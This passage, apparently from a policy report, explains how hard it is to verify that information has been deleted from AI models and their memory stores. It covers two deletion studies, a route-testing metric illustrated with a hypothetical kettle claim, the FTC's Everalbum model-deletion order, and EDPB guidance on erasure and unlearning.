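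In one study of a medical assistant with 2,000 saved memories, researchers deleted the target memories and adjusted the model. Searches of the memory store no longer found the deleted information, but the model still answered 73% of the questions about it correctly. Some of those answers may have come from general medical knowledge, so the figure doesn't measure exactly how often removal failed. Still, the result shows that finding nothing in a memory store is weak evidence that the information is gone from the model's weights.

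In the other study, researchers hid made-up secrets in 50 conversation histories and then deleted the original entries. The assistant's summaries still contained some of the secrets, and the worst-case score for word-for-word extraction was 0.20. Rewriting the summaries lowered the score to 0.11, and deleting both the entries and the summaries lowered it to zero. The researchers didn't test whether a later update could bring the secrets back.

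Xu and colleagues suggest reporting how many routes an operator has tested and how many passed. Suppose the operator lists eight routes by which the kettle claim could reach a customer, tests six and finds that five are clean. It has then tested 75% of the routes and cleared 62.5%. If it dropped the two untested routes from the list, the figures would rise to 100% and 83% even though the system hadn't improved. The operator therefore has to settle the list before testing and can't count an untested route as a pass. The percentages also depend on the list being complete, which nobody can guarantee when records of old copies are missing.

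The operator would have to repeat the tests after rebuilding its index, restoring a backup or fine-tuning the model. A dated report with a promise to retest is therefore more useful to the manufacturer than a written assurance that the page has been permanently removed.

### What regulators accept

Regulators have sometimes ordered companies to delete entire models. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered Everalbum, a photo-storage company, to delete facial-recognition models it had built from its users' photos. Everalbum had to confirm the deletion in a written statement sworn under penalty of perjury. The order relied on the legal consequences of lying. Because it required deleting whole models, nobody had to determine which parts of their weights came from whose photos.

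European regulators have similar powers. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, issued an opinion on AI models in December 2024. According to a summary by Odia Kagan, a lawyer at Fox Rothschild, possible remedies for unlawful use of personal data in training range from fines and deletion of certain people's data to erasure of the whole dataset or the model itself, depending on the facts and on whether the measure is proportionate.

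These powers cover only personal data, so they would apply to the kettle page only if it also accused someone by name, such as the company's founder.

The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), a draft adopted in July, acknowledge that with current technology personal data "cannot be easily deleted from a model" after training. Their most detailed instructions concern sensitive data, such as information about health or political opinions, that a developer collected unintentionally. The developer should delete it from datasets as soon as anyone identifies it, filter the model's outputs and keep monitoring them. If the data still appears in an answer, the developer should act immediately, for example by strengthening the filter.

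The EDPB's draft treats unlearning as a longer-term measure that may offer an alternative to filters or retraining if it can one day guarantee deletion. Developers must be able to demonstrate that their measures work and must verify them regularly, but the draft doesn't specify a test or a pass mark. *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026), a commentary on the legal blog Privacy World, welcomes the draft's candour about these technical limits but argues that its requirements don't always reflect them.

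Companies often struggle to prove deletion even from ordinary databases. *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers*, published by the EDPB in February 2026, describes recurring problems that national regulators found in a coordinated review of how organisations handle erasure requests. Some organisations had trouble deleting data from backups, and others used weak anonymisation in place of deletion. A regulator can at least search a backup for a person's name, but to check a model it would have to rely on the developer's records and on tests like those above. A developer that had only added a filter could pass many of those tests.
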